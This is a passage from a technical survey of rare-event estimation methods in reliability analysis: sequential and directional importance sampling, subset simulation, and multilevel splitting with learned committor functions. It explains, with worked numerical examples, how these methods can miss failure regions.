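On a four-branch system with p ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, the method found all four failure regions when it used four proposals, and its error was 4.5%. With two proposals, it found only the two nearest regions and the error rose to 34%, so it still depends on having enough proposals. A rival cross-entropy mixture with four components found only two regions. It is unclear how much this reduced its accuracy, because Helal and Elvira report errors of several hundred per cent for it in one comparison, but an average estimate only 18% too low, with 45% scatter,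 in another.

These probabilities are also fairly large. Gao and Karniadakis found that every method had its smallest average error in the three-region test at z = 3, so results from that test are weak evidence of how the methods perform at z = 4.5.

### Moving a population towards failure

*Sequential importance sampling* uses the smoothed indicator without relying on a fitted distribution for its estimate. Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020), in *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation*, set out the steps. The algorithm begins with draws from the true distribution and moves them through densities proportional to Φ(−g/σ_j) f, with σ_j falling in each stage. At stage j, every draw has the weight

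w_j = Φ(−g/σ_j) / Φ(−g/σ_{j−1}),

with the denominator equal to 1 in the first stage. The average weight estimates the ratio of the two normalising constants. The algorithm then resamples the draws in proportion to their weights and moves them by Markov chain Monte Carlo so that they follow the new density. The estimate of p is the product of all the average weights, multiplied by the average of 1_F/Φ(−g/σ_T) over the final population, where σ_T is the last value of σ_j.

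Unlike subset simulation, sequential importance sampling does not need nested sets, because its densities are positive everywhere. This lets Wagner and colleagues run the early stages on a coarser version of the simulator that takes less compute. In principle, a chain can also cross the safe set between two failure regions, but this becomes very unlikely once σ_j is small, and resampling can remove the last draw near a region before then.

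In *Rare event estimation with sequential directional importance sampling (SDIS)*, Cheng, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) ran SDIS 300 times on a four-branch system with p = 1.058 × 10⁻⁵. The average estimate was 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 39% too low, and each run used about 6,000 evaluations of g. The Markov chains drew candidates from a normal mixture with four components, the right number for this problem.

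### Magnifying the inputs

Cheng and his co-authors' method looks for all the failure regions at the start by multiplying every standard normal input by σ₁ = 3 and drawing inputs until 100 of them fail. In the two-region example, this moves the boundaries from 4 and 5 standard deviations to 1.33 and 1.67. The probability of failure is then 0.135, so about 740 draws are enough. About 68 of the 100 failures lie beyond the first boundary, and the other 32 lie beyond the second only. These counts don't depend on g in the safe set, so Breitung's kinks have no effect at this stage.

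Each failure defines a direction from the origin. Along it, the algorithm searches for the distance r at which the original system begins to fail. If the system keeps failing beyond r, the failure probability along that direction is P(R > r), where R is the distance of a standard normal point from the origin. With two inputs, this is exp(−r²/2). With the inputs magnified by σ, the boundary is at r/σ instead, so lowering the magnification from σ₁ to σ₂ changes the failure probability by the factor

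S₁ = average over the directions of P(R > r/σ₂) / P(R > r/σ₁).

The algorithm chooses σ₂ to keep these ratios from varying too much, resamples the directions in proportion to their ratios, and moves the resampled directions by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It repeats these steps until the magnification is 1. The estimate is the failure probability under the first magnification multiplied by all the factors.

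Cheng and his co-authors tested the method on a system with two distinct failure regions and a reference failure probability of p = 1.10 × 10⁻⁸, estimated from 10¹¹ crude Monte Carlo runs. Over 300 repetitions, the method's estimates had a coefficient of variation of 18% to 23%, depending on the settings, and each estimate took 2,000 to 3,900 evaluations of g. Subset simulation and sequential importance sampling each took nearly 8,000 evaluations, with coefficients of variation of 27% for one and 55% for the other.

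Magnification favours wide failure regions over compact ones. Suppose the system fails when u₂ exceeds 5 or when the inputs fall in a disc of radius 0.1 around (4, 0). The disc contributes 86% of the failure probability p, but after a threefold magnification only 0.5% of sampled failures fall in it. A sample of 100 failures therefore has a 62% chance of including none from the disc, in which case the estimate is about a seventh of p.

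The search along each direction can also go wrong, because a ray may enter a failure region, leave it and enter another. Cheng, Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, give an example with p = 3.71 × 10⁻⁵. The original algorithm finds only one boundary point per direction, and its estimates averaged 5.09 × 10⁻⁶, also about a seventh of p, with a reported relative error of 11%. The enhanced version fits a statistical model to g along each ray and uses it to look for every crossing within the relevant range of distances. Its estimates averaged 3.77 × 10⁻⁵ over 300 repetitions, with a coefficient of variation of 17%, but it took about 3,500 evaluations of g per run instead of 1,250.

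## Subset simulation when the failure set splits into pieces

Subset simulation, like the cross-entropy method, ranks its draws by g and keeps the best tenth. It then starts a short random walk from each surviving draw, instead of fitting a distribution to them, and the walks supply the draws for the next stage. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced the method in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), with tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes as the main application. It needs no gradients, but it can lose a failure region in much the same way as the cross-entropy method.

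### The algorithm

The analyst chooses a number of draws per level, N, and a level probability p₀, usually 0.1. The algorithm then works in standard normal space:

1. Draw N inputs from the standard normal distribution and compute g for each.
2. Sort the draws by g and set the threshold b so that a fraction p₀ of them have g ≤ b.
3. Use these Np₀ draws as seeds. From each seed, run a Markov chain of 1/p₀ states, counting the seed, that never leaves the set where g ≤ b. This gives N draws from the new level.
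4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least Np₀ of the N draws fail.
5. If this took L thresholds and n_F of the last N draws fail, report p₀ᴸ n_F/N.

Au and Beck's chains apply the usual acceptance rule to each input separately, comparing only that input's density at the new and old values. If the algorithm rejects a change, the input keeps its old value. After going through all the inputs, it runs the simulator once on the assembled point and returns to the old point if g is above b. This component-wise version matters most when there are many inputs.

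The candidates' spread affects efficiency because small steps produce draws that are nearly copies of each other, while large steps are often rejected, which produces exact copies. In *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011) recommend adjusting the spread at each level so that the chains accept 30% to 50% of candidates. They also show that any p₀ between 0.1 and 0.3 is about equally efficient.

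### The error formula

For level j, let p_j be the conditional probability and m the length of each chain. The relative error of the estimate of p_j is

δ_j = √( (1 − p_j)(1 + γ_j) / (N p_j) ), with γ_j = 2 Σ (1 − i/m) ρ_j(i), summed over i from 1 to m − 1.

Here ρ_j(i) is the correlation between the indicators of two states i steps apart in the same chain, where a state's indicator is 1 if it passes the next threshold and 0 otherwise. With independent draws, γ_j is zero and the formula reduces to the one for crude Monte Carlo. An estimate from N correlated draws has the same variance as one from N/(1 + γ_j) independent draws. The usual estimate of the overall relative error is √(Σ δ_j²), which treats the levels as uncorrelated.

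Breitung objects to the confidence intervals that analysts build from this figure. He ran subset simulation 500 times on the product example with two equally likely regions, and the estimates were too skewed to fit a normal distribution. Their logarithms were approximately normal, so he considers an interval on the logarithmic scale more meaningful.

Zuev and colleagues say the formula for δ_j assumes that chains from different seeds are uncorrelated, which they admit may be false, and that each chain is *ergodic*. An ergodic chain can get from any part of the set to any other, so its long-run averages match those of its stationary distribution.

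### When the chains stop crossing

In the two-region example, every threshold set is a union of two half-planes, like the failure set. With Breitung's kinked g, the first set is u₁ > 1.65 or u₂ > 1.615, and about 5% of the draws in one half-plane also lie in the other. A chain can cross through this overlap. The second set is u₁ > 3.73 or u₂ > 2.33. Among draws with u₂ above 2.33, only about one in 10,600 has u₁ above 3.73, and a chain cannot cross from there without producing a state with u₁ above 3.73. A chain of ten states therefore almost never crosses, even though it is still ergodic.

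The method does not strictly need the chains to cross between regions. The seeds already follow the distribution of the new level, so the chains need no burn-in and, on average, the seeds fall in each region in the right proportion. But in a single run with few seeds, the proportion can be far from the average, and chains that don't cross cannot correct it.

### The two-region example, level by level

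The exact probabilities show how close the method comes to losing the dominant region. The table assumes 500 draws per level, which gives 50 seeds.

| Probability of the set | Threshold b | Set | Share with u₁ beyond its boundary | Expected seeds there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0.685 | u₁ > 1.65 or u₂ > 1.615 | 49% | 25 |
| 10⁻² | 0.267 | u₁ > 3.73 or u₂ > 2.33 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.189 | u₁ > 3.81 or u₂ > 3.11 | 7% | 3.5 |
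| 10⁻⁴ | 0.111 | u₁ > 3.89 or u₂ > 3.89 | 50% | 25 |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ (failure) | 0 | u₁ > 4 or u₂ > 5 | 99% | – |

Near the origin, g falls ten times as fast with u₂ as with u₁, so the second threshold discards nearly everything on the u₁ side. Further out, g falls faster with u₁, so each of the next two thresholds removes only about a quarter of the remaining probability on the u₁ side, compared with about 90% or more on the u₂ side. The dominant region, which is on the u₁ side, therefore regains its share, but only if at least one seed on that side passes the second threshold.

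If none does, the remaining levels measure the wrong half-plane, and the run returns about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ after six thresholds instead of four. The error formula gives a relative error of 34% if the draws are treated as independent, or 63% if they come from chains with γ_j = 3 at every level. Both figures are far too small to indicate that the estimate might be wrong by a factor of 111.

With independent draws, the chance of having no seed past the second threshold would be 62%. In practice it is higher, because neighbouring states of a chain are similar and the survivors come in groups. In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran the standard method 100 times on this example, and 77 runs never reached the neighbourhood of (4, 0).

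The other 23 runs overestimated p. A single surviving seed is 2% of the 50 seeds, more than twice the share it should represent, and several surviving seeds overstate that share further. The 100 estimates averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so if the 77 runs returned about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ each, the other 23 must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, three times the true value. Kinnear and DiazDelaO found two peaks in the distribution of estimates and very few estimates near p.

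### More draws per level

With 10,000 draws per level, there are 1,000 seeds, and the expected number past the second threshold on the u₁ side is 9.5. If groups of survivors arise independently, the chance of missing the region falls from 77% to 0.77²⁰, or about 0.5%. A run that keeps the region takes about 46,000 evaluations of g, compared with 2,300 with 500 draws per level and about 3.1 million for crude Monte Carlo at a 10% error.

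Kanjilal and Bect measured the effect of sample size with 10,000 runs at each setting and a level probability of 0.2. The table's last column gives the root-mean-square error of the base-10 logarithm of the estimate. A run that returns 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ has a log error of 2.05.

| Draws per level | Mean estimate | Coefficient of variation | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 407% | 2.14 |
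| 500 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 290% | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 192% | 1.56 |
| 4,000 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 92% | 0.71 |

The mean estimate is close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every row, even though most runs with 500 draws per level give estimates that are far too low. A few high estimates balance the many low ones, as with importance sampling around the wrong point. At 4,000 draws per level, a log error of 0.71 implies that at most about 12% of runs missed the region entirely. The coefficient of variation is still 92%. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, it would be about 58% at 10,000 draws per level.

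So Breitung's example shows that the number of draws subset simulation needs depends on the smallest share at any intermediate level, which the analyst does not know. Breitung concedes that enough draws will always give a good estimate, but says the problem is that users cannot tell when they need more.

### Four equally likely regions

Breitung also tested g = 15 − |u₁u₂|, which has four failure regions of equal probability, one in each quadrant. The exact failure probability is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁸. In 50 runs with 500 draws per level, the method found:

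| Regions found | Runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 9 |

Subset simulation multiplies conditional probabilities, so losing a quadrant at a later level does not by itself lower the estimate of p. Breitung infers that the method may systematically underestimate p, even when the analyst combines several runs, but this would be true of a method that adds up the probabilities of the regions it finds, as a design-point analysis does. Suppose each quadrant's part of the threshold set has probability π_k at level k. The next factor is 4π_{k+1}/(4π_k) when all four quadrants are populated and 3π_{k+1}/(3π_k) when only three are, and the two are equal. The estimate keeps the factor of four from the early levels, when all four quadrants still had draws.

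More generally, suppose a run loses a region that holds a share s_k of the threshold set at level k and a share s of the final failure probability. If everything else is exact, the run returns

p (1 − s)/(1 − s_k).

When the two shares are equal, as in Breitung's four-region test, the estimate is still p. In the two-region example, s_k is 0.9% and s is 99.1%, so the estimate is about p/110. If the lost region's share would have shrunk, the estimate is too high.

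Kanjilal and Bect ran the four-region test 10,000 times per setting, with 12 in place of 15. The exact probability is then 1.35 × 10⁻⁶. The mean estimate was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶ with 500 draws per level and 1.38 × 10⁻⁶ with 4,000, so the method did not underestimate on average. They also attribute this to all the regions being equally important. But an analyst who uses the draws to learn how a system fails still gets an incomplete answer. If a designer then reinforces the structure against only three of the four failures, a quarter of the failure probability remains.

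### Rewriting g without changing the failures

Like the cross-entropy method, subset simulation is sensitive to how g behaves in the safe set. To show this, Breitung takes a system that fails if u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4. With g = min(5 − u₁, 4 + u₂), the method gives about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, as it should. He then replaces the second term with a logistic function,

1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5,

which is zero at the same place, and reports that the draws converge on (5, 0) and give 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

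The formula in Breitung's 2017 preprint cannot produce this result. Near the origin, the logistic term is just under 0.5, while 5 − u₁ is about 5. The best tenth of the draws are almost exactly those with u₂ below −1.28, because 5 − u₁ is smaller than the logistic term only when u₁ is above 4.5. The method therefore moves towards (0, −4), the correct region. Readers should check the formula in the version he published in 2019 before relying on the example.

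The principle still holds. Multiplying the logistic term by ten leaves the failure set unchanged but raises the term to about 5 near the origin. The first threshold set is then roughly u₁ > 1.29 or u₂ < −3.04, and only 1.2% of it lies on the correct side. With 500 draws, there is a 56% chance that no seed lies on that side.

In *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2018) similarly found that the method's performance on systems with several components can be sensitive to how the analyst writes each component's limit-state function. Normalising the functions removes the effect of different scales but does not help with nonlinear forms such as exponentials. It can even do harm in the two-region example, where dividing each component by its value at the origin reduces the share of the first threshold set on the u₁ side from 49%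 to about 0.15%.

Yang and colleagues propose a generalised algorithm that gives consistent results under any rewriting that preserves each component's failure set and the ordering of its values. It works with the components' separate functions, so it doesn't directly help an analyst whose simulator returns a single number.

### Failures that the early levels do not foreshadow

In their 2014 book on subset simulation, Au and Wang had already described a difficult case, which Breitung calls their black swan example. By his account, the draws move in the right direction but may not be spread widely enough to reach the failure region. Au and Wang suggest plotting the estimated probability that g ≤ b against b and looking for a sudden bend, or dogleg.

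Breitung doubts that such a plot would expose the problem in his own examples. In the two-region example, the kink in g₂ makes the curve bend sharply whether or not the run has kept the dominant region. The probability falls by a factor of 1.6 as b goes from 0.5 to 0.3, and by a factor of almost 290 as b goes from 0.3 to 0.1. A second bend, where the curve flattens below b = 0.1, appears only in runs that kept the region. An analyst might look more closely after seeing the plot, but could not tell from it that a region is missing.

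In another of Breitung's examples, the system fails when 1.5x₁² + x₂² exceeds 52. The first input is standard normal, and so is the second up to 3.5, above which it has a much heavier Pareto tail. Near the centre, g falls faster along the x₁ axis, and the draws in the run that Breitung shows move along that axis. Failures caused by a large x₁ have a total probability below 10⁻⁸, while those caused by a large x₂ have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A run that keeps only the x₁ failures would therefore underestimate the failure probability by a factor of several hundred. The documentation for OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* now warns users about both Au and Wang's example and Breitung's.

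### Separate thresholds for separate directions

Ranking all the draws together causes the damage, so one remedy is to rank them in groups. Kanjilal and Bect divide the input space into cones around the origin, called *bins*, and give each bin its own sequence of thresholds. They keep the best fifth of the draws in each bin, even if every draw in that bin is worse than those elsewhere. The estimate is the sum of the bins' failure probabilities. The algorithm stops when the bins that haven't yet reached failure could add no more than 0.1% to the total.

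In the two-region example, using two bins that separate the failure regions reduced the log error from 1.89 to 0.50 at 500 draws per level, and from 0.71 to 0.17 at 4,000. With the bins u₁ < 0 and u₁ > 0, the error was 1.88 at 500 draws and 0.75 at 4,000, no better than the standard method. The bin u₁ > 0 contains all of the dominant region and half of the other, so one threshold still selects among draws from both.

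On the four-region test, all four regions kept samples, but bins made the estimate slightly worse because each bin's thresholds were based on fewer draws. Kanjilal and Bect suggest that engineers who know how a system tends to fail could choose the bins accordingly. Without such knowledge, using one bin for each combination of signs would require 2ᵈ bins for d inputs, or more than a thousand for ten inputs.

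Kinnear and DiazDelaO let the algorithm find the groups itself. They called the method *branching subset simulation* and published it in 2025 as niching subset simulation. After each level it does the following:

1. Pick some of the draws at random and evaluate g at the midpoint of every pair.
2. Link two draws if g at their midpoint is no higher than the larger of their own values of g.
3. Divide the resulting network into clusters whose members are densely linked to each other.
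4. Fit linear boundaries between the clusters, which divides the whole input space into parts.
5. Continue subset simulation separately in each part, with its own thresholds, and add the resulting estimates.

In the two-region example, the draws (2, 0) and (0, 2) have g = 0.65 and g = 0.3. At their midpoint, (1, 1), g is 0.75, so the algorithm doesn't link them. The draws (2, 0) and (2, 1) both have g = 0.65, as does their midpoint, so the algorithm links them. Half of the first threshold set is still on the dominant region's side, so the algorithm has a good chance of separating the two sides before the second threshold removes one.

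Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared the methods using sets of 100 runs. For the same number of evaluations of g, branching gave a lower mean squared logarithmic error at every setting they tried. Its advantage was smaller but remained when they added 48 inputs with no effect on g. Testing every pair among 45 draws requires 990 extra evaluations, so the method uses only a sample of the draws. Their comparison ignores the time spent on clustering and fitting boundaries, which is reasonable if the simulator is slow. They acknowledge that a branch can end early when it receives too few seeds.

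Branching can only separate regions that already contain draws. If a failure region is a small pocket, and g gives no sign of it until a draw is very close, the algorithm has nothing to cluster. The same limitation applies to several other responses to Breitung's paper that Kinnear and DiazDelaO list, such as reweighting the seeds so that some come from draws with less promising values of g.

### What repeated runs reveal

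Repeating the whole calculation is the simplest check, and it works fairly well in the two-region example. At 500 draws per level, the chance that every run misses the dominant region is 77% for one run, 27% for five, 7% for ten and 0.5% for twenty. Twenty runs of this size take somewhat more computation than one run with 10,000 draws per level and are about as likely to find the region. Their estimates also fall into two groups that differ by a factor of several hundred, which is a sign that something is wrong.

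The final estimate then depends heavily on how the analyst combines the runs. The mean of Kinnear and DiazDelaO's 100 estimates is 25% below p, but their median must be near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, since 77 of the runs missed the region. Discarding the unusually high estimates as outliers would remove the runs that found it.

In the four-region test, repeated runs can agree on p even though each misses some regions, so the analyst has to compare where the failures lie in each run. Breitung's 50 runs found 2.9 of the four regions on average, so a given region was missing from 27% of runs. If runs are independent, the combined samples from five runs have about a 0.6% chance of missing at least one region.

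Agreement between runs is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate when the bottleneck is narrow. If a region were a hundred times less likely to survive the bottleneck than in the two-region example, the chance that 100 runs would all miss it would be about 79%, roughly the same as for a single run in that example. If they did all miss it, their estimates would agree but be far too low.

Breitung recommends using subset simulation only when an independent method can verify the result. A gradient search would be a good choice for his two-region example. More than 90% of searches from random starting points lead to (4, 0), the design point that 77 of the 100 subset simulation runs missed.

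## Multilevel splitting and the choice of level function

Some systems fail through a random process over time, as when a molecule shakes until it changes shape or a queue grows until it overflows. The process starts near a safe set A, and p is the probability that it reaches a failure set B before it returns to A. *Multilevel splitting* estimates p by copying the simulated paths that come closest to failure. Subset simulation applies the same idea to inputs that stay fixed during a run. The analyst must supply a *level function* ξ, which scores how close a state is to failure. The estimate is right on average for any ξ, but with a poor choice nearly every run can give an estimate that is far too low.

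### Copying paths at fixed levels

Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951 for particles passing through matter. A random walk on the whole numbers shows how it works. The walk starts at 1, moves up one with probability 1/3 or down one with probability 2/3 at each step, and fails if it reaches 20 before 0. The probability of failure is 1/(2²⁰ − 1), or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The analyst sets a threshold at each number from 2 to 19. When a path first reaches a threshold, R copies replace it and continue independently. If N paths start and M copies reach 20, the estimate is M/(N R¹⁸), because splitting at 18 thresholds can turn each starting path into up to R¹⁸ copies.

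Above the first few numbers, a path that has reached one threshold has about an even chance of reaching the next before it falls to 0. With R = 2, the number of paths therefore stays roughly constant, and about one copy reaches 20 for every four starting paths. With R = 3, about 370 copies reach 20 for every starting path, and computing time grows accordingly. With R = 1, the method is crude Monte Carlo. In *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998) prove that, in general, splitting can be asymptotically efficient as the number of levels grows only if the expected number of paths neither grows nor shrinks exponentially from level to level.

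For a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when the probability of reaching the next level is the same at every level, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). Placing the levels this way requires knowing the probabilities the analyst is trying to estimate.

### Letting the paths set the levels

Cérou and Guyader proposed *adaptive multilevel splitting* in 2007 to avoid this problem. The version most often analysed discards one path at a time:

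1. Simulate n paths from the start, each until it reaches A or B.
2. Find the highest value of ξ that each path reached.
3. Discard the path with the lowest maximum, and call that maximum z.
4. Pick one of the other paths at random. Copy it up to the moment it first rises above z, then continue the copy with fresh random numbers until it reaches A or B.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every path has passed a top level, chosen so that no path can enter B without passing it.
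6. If this took J discards, report (1 − 1/n)ᴶ times the share of the final paths that reached B.

Each discard raises the level just enough to exclude one of the n paths, which gives the factor 1 − 1/n. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) finds that for large n, adaptive levels give the same variance as optimally placed fixed levels.

When several paths tie for the lowest maximum, the algorithm must discard all K of them together and multiply the estimate by 1 − K/n. In the random walk, about two thirds of the initial paths step straight down to 0, so they all have a maximum of 1. In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) tested a version that replaced only one of the tied paths at a time, using a particle that drifts away from failure in discrete time steps. Its estimates averaged 1.4 ×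 10⁻¹², too low by a factor of 86 compared with the true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This bias shrinks as the time step does, because ties become less common.

Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any level function, number of paths and number of discards per round, provided that ties are handled correctly.

### The committor

The *committor* h(x) is the probability of reaching B before A when the process starts at x. It is 0 in A and 1 in B. In between, its value at x equals its average value after one more step, so for the random walk

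h(x) = ⅓ h(x + 1) + ⅔ h(x − 1), with h(0) = 0 and h(20) = 1.

The probability of failure from position x is h(x) = (2ˣ − 1)/(2²⁰ − 1). A walk that has reached 10 is halfway to failure by position, but its chance of failing is only about one in a thousand.

When ξ is the committor, every state on a given level has the same chance of failing, so it makes no difference which survivor the algorithm copies. For a process that moves continuously, J then follows a Poisson distribution with mean −n ln p. The average of (1 − 1/n)ᴶ under this distribution is exactly p, and its relative variance is

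p^(−1/n) − 1 ≈ −ln p / n.

At p = 10⁻⁶, a 10% error takes about 1,400 paths and 19,000 restarts, compared with 10⁸ complete paths for crude Monte Carlo. (The random walk, whose levels can only be whole numbers, needs about 2,100 paths.)

For other level functions, a theorem by Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, shows how much accuracy is lost. As n grows,

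n × relative variance → −ln p + (2/p²) ∫ s V(s) ds, from s = p to s = 1.

Here s is the probability of reaching a level, and V(s) is the variance of the committor over the points where paths first reach that level. If ξ is the committor, V is zero and only the first term remains. Any ξ that ranks states differently makes the second term positive. Because the committor lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed about 2/p, so even with the worst level function, splitting needs at most about twice as many paths as crude Monte Carlo. When p is 10⁻⁶, the total in the worst case is about 145,000 times the total in the best case.

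In one dimension, any increasing function of position ranks paths in the same order, so position works as well as the committor for the random walk. The choice of level function matters only when paths can reach the same level at different places.

### When the early leaders are on the wrong route

Suppose that a system can fail by two routes and that the analyst's level function puts an intermediate level partway along both:

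| Route | Chance of reaching the level | Chance of failing from there | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy start | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Hard start | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ |

The route with the hard start accounts for 99% of failures but only 0.1% of the paths that reach the intermediate level. If a run has 100 independent paths at that level, there is a 90% chance that all of them are on the other route. The run then returns about 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of p, even if every later step is exact. Applying the relative variance formula −ln p / n to that estimate gives a relative error of 43%.

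In the other 10% of runs, at least one path is on the important route. One path in 100 is ten times the route's true share, so the estimate is near 10⁻⁵, ten times too high. The estimator is unbiased, so the average over all runs is p, but hardly any run gives an estimate near p. A run would need about 3,000 paths at the intermediate level to have a 95% chance of at least one being on the important route.

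Using the committor as the level function removes this bottleneck. Consider the level where the committor is 10⁻⁴. If paths don't switch routes, those with the hard start must reach this level with probability 10⁻², since 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ gives their known contribution of 10⁻⁶. By the same argument, paths with the easy start reach it with probability 10⁻⁴. The important route therefore has 99% of the paths at this level and at every other level. This avoids the mismatch in shares that makes subset simulation lose a region.

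Glasserman and colleagues analysed this mismatch in general. Suppose that paths rarely enter an intermediate level through a certain set of states, but the paths that go on to fail usually entered through those states. They prove that the estimate then has *apparent bias*. As failure becomes rarer, the estimate will almost certainly be too low if the number of runs grows too slowly for any path to be likely to enter through those states, even if that number grows without limit. If nearly all failures pass through those states, the ratio of the estimate to p tends to zero.

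They tested this on two queues in series, where the rare event is that both queues reach a large target length before the system empties. In their first case, the most likely way for this to happen is that the first queue grows well past its target and then drains into the second. The intermediate levels were scaled-down versions of the final one, so splitting favoured paths on which both queues grew together. After 16 hours of computing and about 12 billion simulated events, the estimate of one of the smaller probabilities was too low by five orders of magnitude.

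In the second case, they chose arrival and service rates for which both queues do tend to grow together. The estimates were much better, but for the rarest events the 99% confidence interval still did not contain the true value. Glasserman and colleagues show numerically that splitting is not asymptotically efficient here either. Matching the levels to the most likely path is therefore not enough, because less likely entry points can still have too high a chance of leading to failure. A later article, *On efficiency of multilevel splitting*, constructs an asymptotically efficient splitting scheme that needs only a large-deviations analysis.

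### Two channels between two wells

Bréhier and colleagues studied a particle that moves at random in a landscape with two deep wells, one near (−1, 0) and the other near (1, 0). The particle starts beside the left well, and "failure" means reaching the right well before falling back into the left one. The upper channel between the wells passes through a shallow dip near (0, 1.5), and the lower channel crosses a ridge near (0, −0.5). The table below compares two level functions, the distance from the left well and the horizontal position. Each run used 100 paths, and at the lowest temperature in the table there were six million runs for each level function.

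| | Distance from the left well | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a non-zero estimate | 62% | 92% |
| Of these, upper channel only | 51% | 0.04% |
| Of these, lower channel only | 48% | 99% |
| Of these, both channels | 1% | 1% |
| Mean estimate, upper-only runs | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mean estimate, lower-only runs | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Mean estimate, all runs | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

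About three quarters of the true probability p comes from the upper channel. When ξ is the horizontal position, almost no run ends there, plausibly because a particle has to climb before it can enter the upper channel, and climbing barely increases ξ. A typical run therefore measures only the lower channel and returns less than a third of p. The few runs that end in the upper channel return more than 2,000 times p on average, which brings the mean over all runs to roughly p.

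When ξ is the horizontal position, the 95% interval for the upper channel's contribution is still (5.0 ± 3.5) × 10⁻¹¹ after six million runs, compared with (4.6 ± 0.1) × 10⁻¹¹ when ξ is the distance from the left well. For the lower channel, the two level functions are about equally precise.

Runs with the better level function also return an estimate of zero more often. Many paths get stuck in the shallow dip, which is almost as far from the left well as the top level is, and then fall back. Almost all the successful runs with this level function end with every path in the same channel. Such a run can give a reasonable estimate of p while showing only one of the ways to fail, as with subset simulation on four equally likely regions.

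In a second experiment, Bréhier and colleagues varied the number of routes with a single parameter. With one route, estimates from four level functions had similar scatter, even at probabilities too small for crude Monte Carlo to check. With two routes and a probability of about the same size, estimates using the horizontal position scattered far more than those using the other three functions. The larger scatter therefore came from having two routes that the level function treated unequally, and a small probability alone was not enough to cause it.

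### Why an unbiased estimate is usually too low

As with importance sampling around the wrong design point, a few very high estimates offset many low ones. Some of this skew remains even when the committor is the level function, because the estimate is a product of many random factors. Bréhier and colleagues give a limiting formula in which the median estimate with n paths is p^(1 + 1/(2n)). For p = 10⁻⁹, this median is 90% of p with 100 paths and 35% with 10.

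Poor level functions produce much more skew. In the two-channel experiment with horizontal position as the level function, the 100 largest of the six million estimates, or one run in 60,000, accounted for about three quarters of the mean. An analyst who made 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of seeing no estimate that large.

Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several level functions and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. This works because the estimator is unbiased, so its expected value is the same for every level function. At a still lower temperature, the intervals did not overlap even after six million runs, which correctly indicated that the estimates were unreliable.

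The check is weaker if the level functions favour the same route. The experiment included a third one, based on the distance to the right well, which behaved much like the horizontal position. Without the 100 largest estimates, the means were:

| Level function | Mean without the 100 largest estimates |
|---|---|
| Distance from the left well | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Distance to the right well | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
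| Horizontal position | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

An analyst who compared only the last two would see good agreement on an answer that is more than four times too low.

### Learning the committor from simulated paths

The committor is unknown in most problems, because its value at the starting point is p, the probability being estimated. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) calls the committor infeasible in most cases and studies its limit as the noise becomes small, where large-deviations theory describes how hard it is to get from each state to B. The alternative is to learn an approximation from simulated paths.

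Molecular simulation has the most active literature on this. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), a review of that field, reports that many researchers consider the committor the ideal coordinate for describing rare events. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) dates the use of neural networks for the committor to a 2019 paper by Khoo and co-authors. One can train a network on direct estimates of the committor by launching many paths from each of a set of states and recording the fraction that reach B first. But a state with committor h needs on the order of 1/h paths, as in crude Monte Carlo.

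Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, instead alternate between learning and splitting. They start with 20 short paths near each of the two wells and train a small neural network on them. The network's output then serves as the level function for adaptive splitting in both directions. They cut all the resulting paths, including those that fell back, into short pieces and retrain the network on the larger collection. The training penalises the network when the change in its output along a piece of path differs from the change that the equations of motion imply for a true committor. It uses the logarithm of the committor so that errors near the starting well, where the values are tiny, still affect the training.

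They tested the learned level function on a two-dimensional landscape with a Z-shaped path between the wells. They compared it with straight-line progress from one well to the other and with a committor computed on a fine grid, which is feasible in two dimensions. Each estimate comes from ten runs of 100 paths and has a 95% interval.

| Level function | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
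| Straight-line progress | (0.34 ± 0.66) × 10⁻⁷ | (0.09 ± 0.15) × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned committor | (4.4 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁷ | (6.6 ± 1.5) × 10⁻⁷ |
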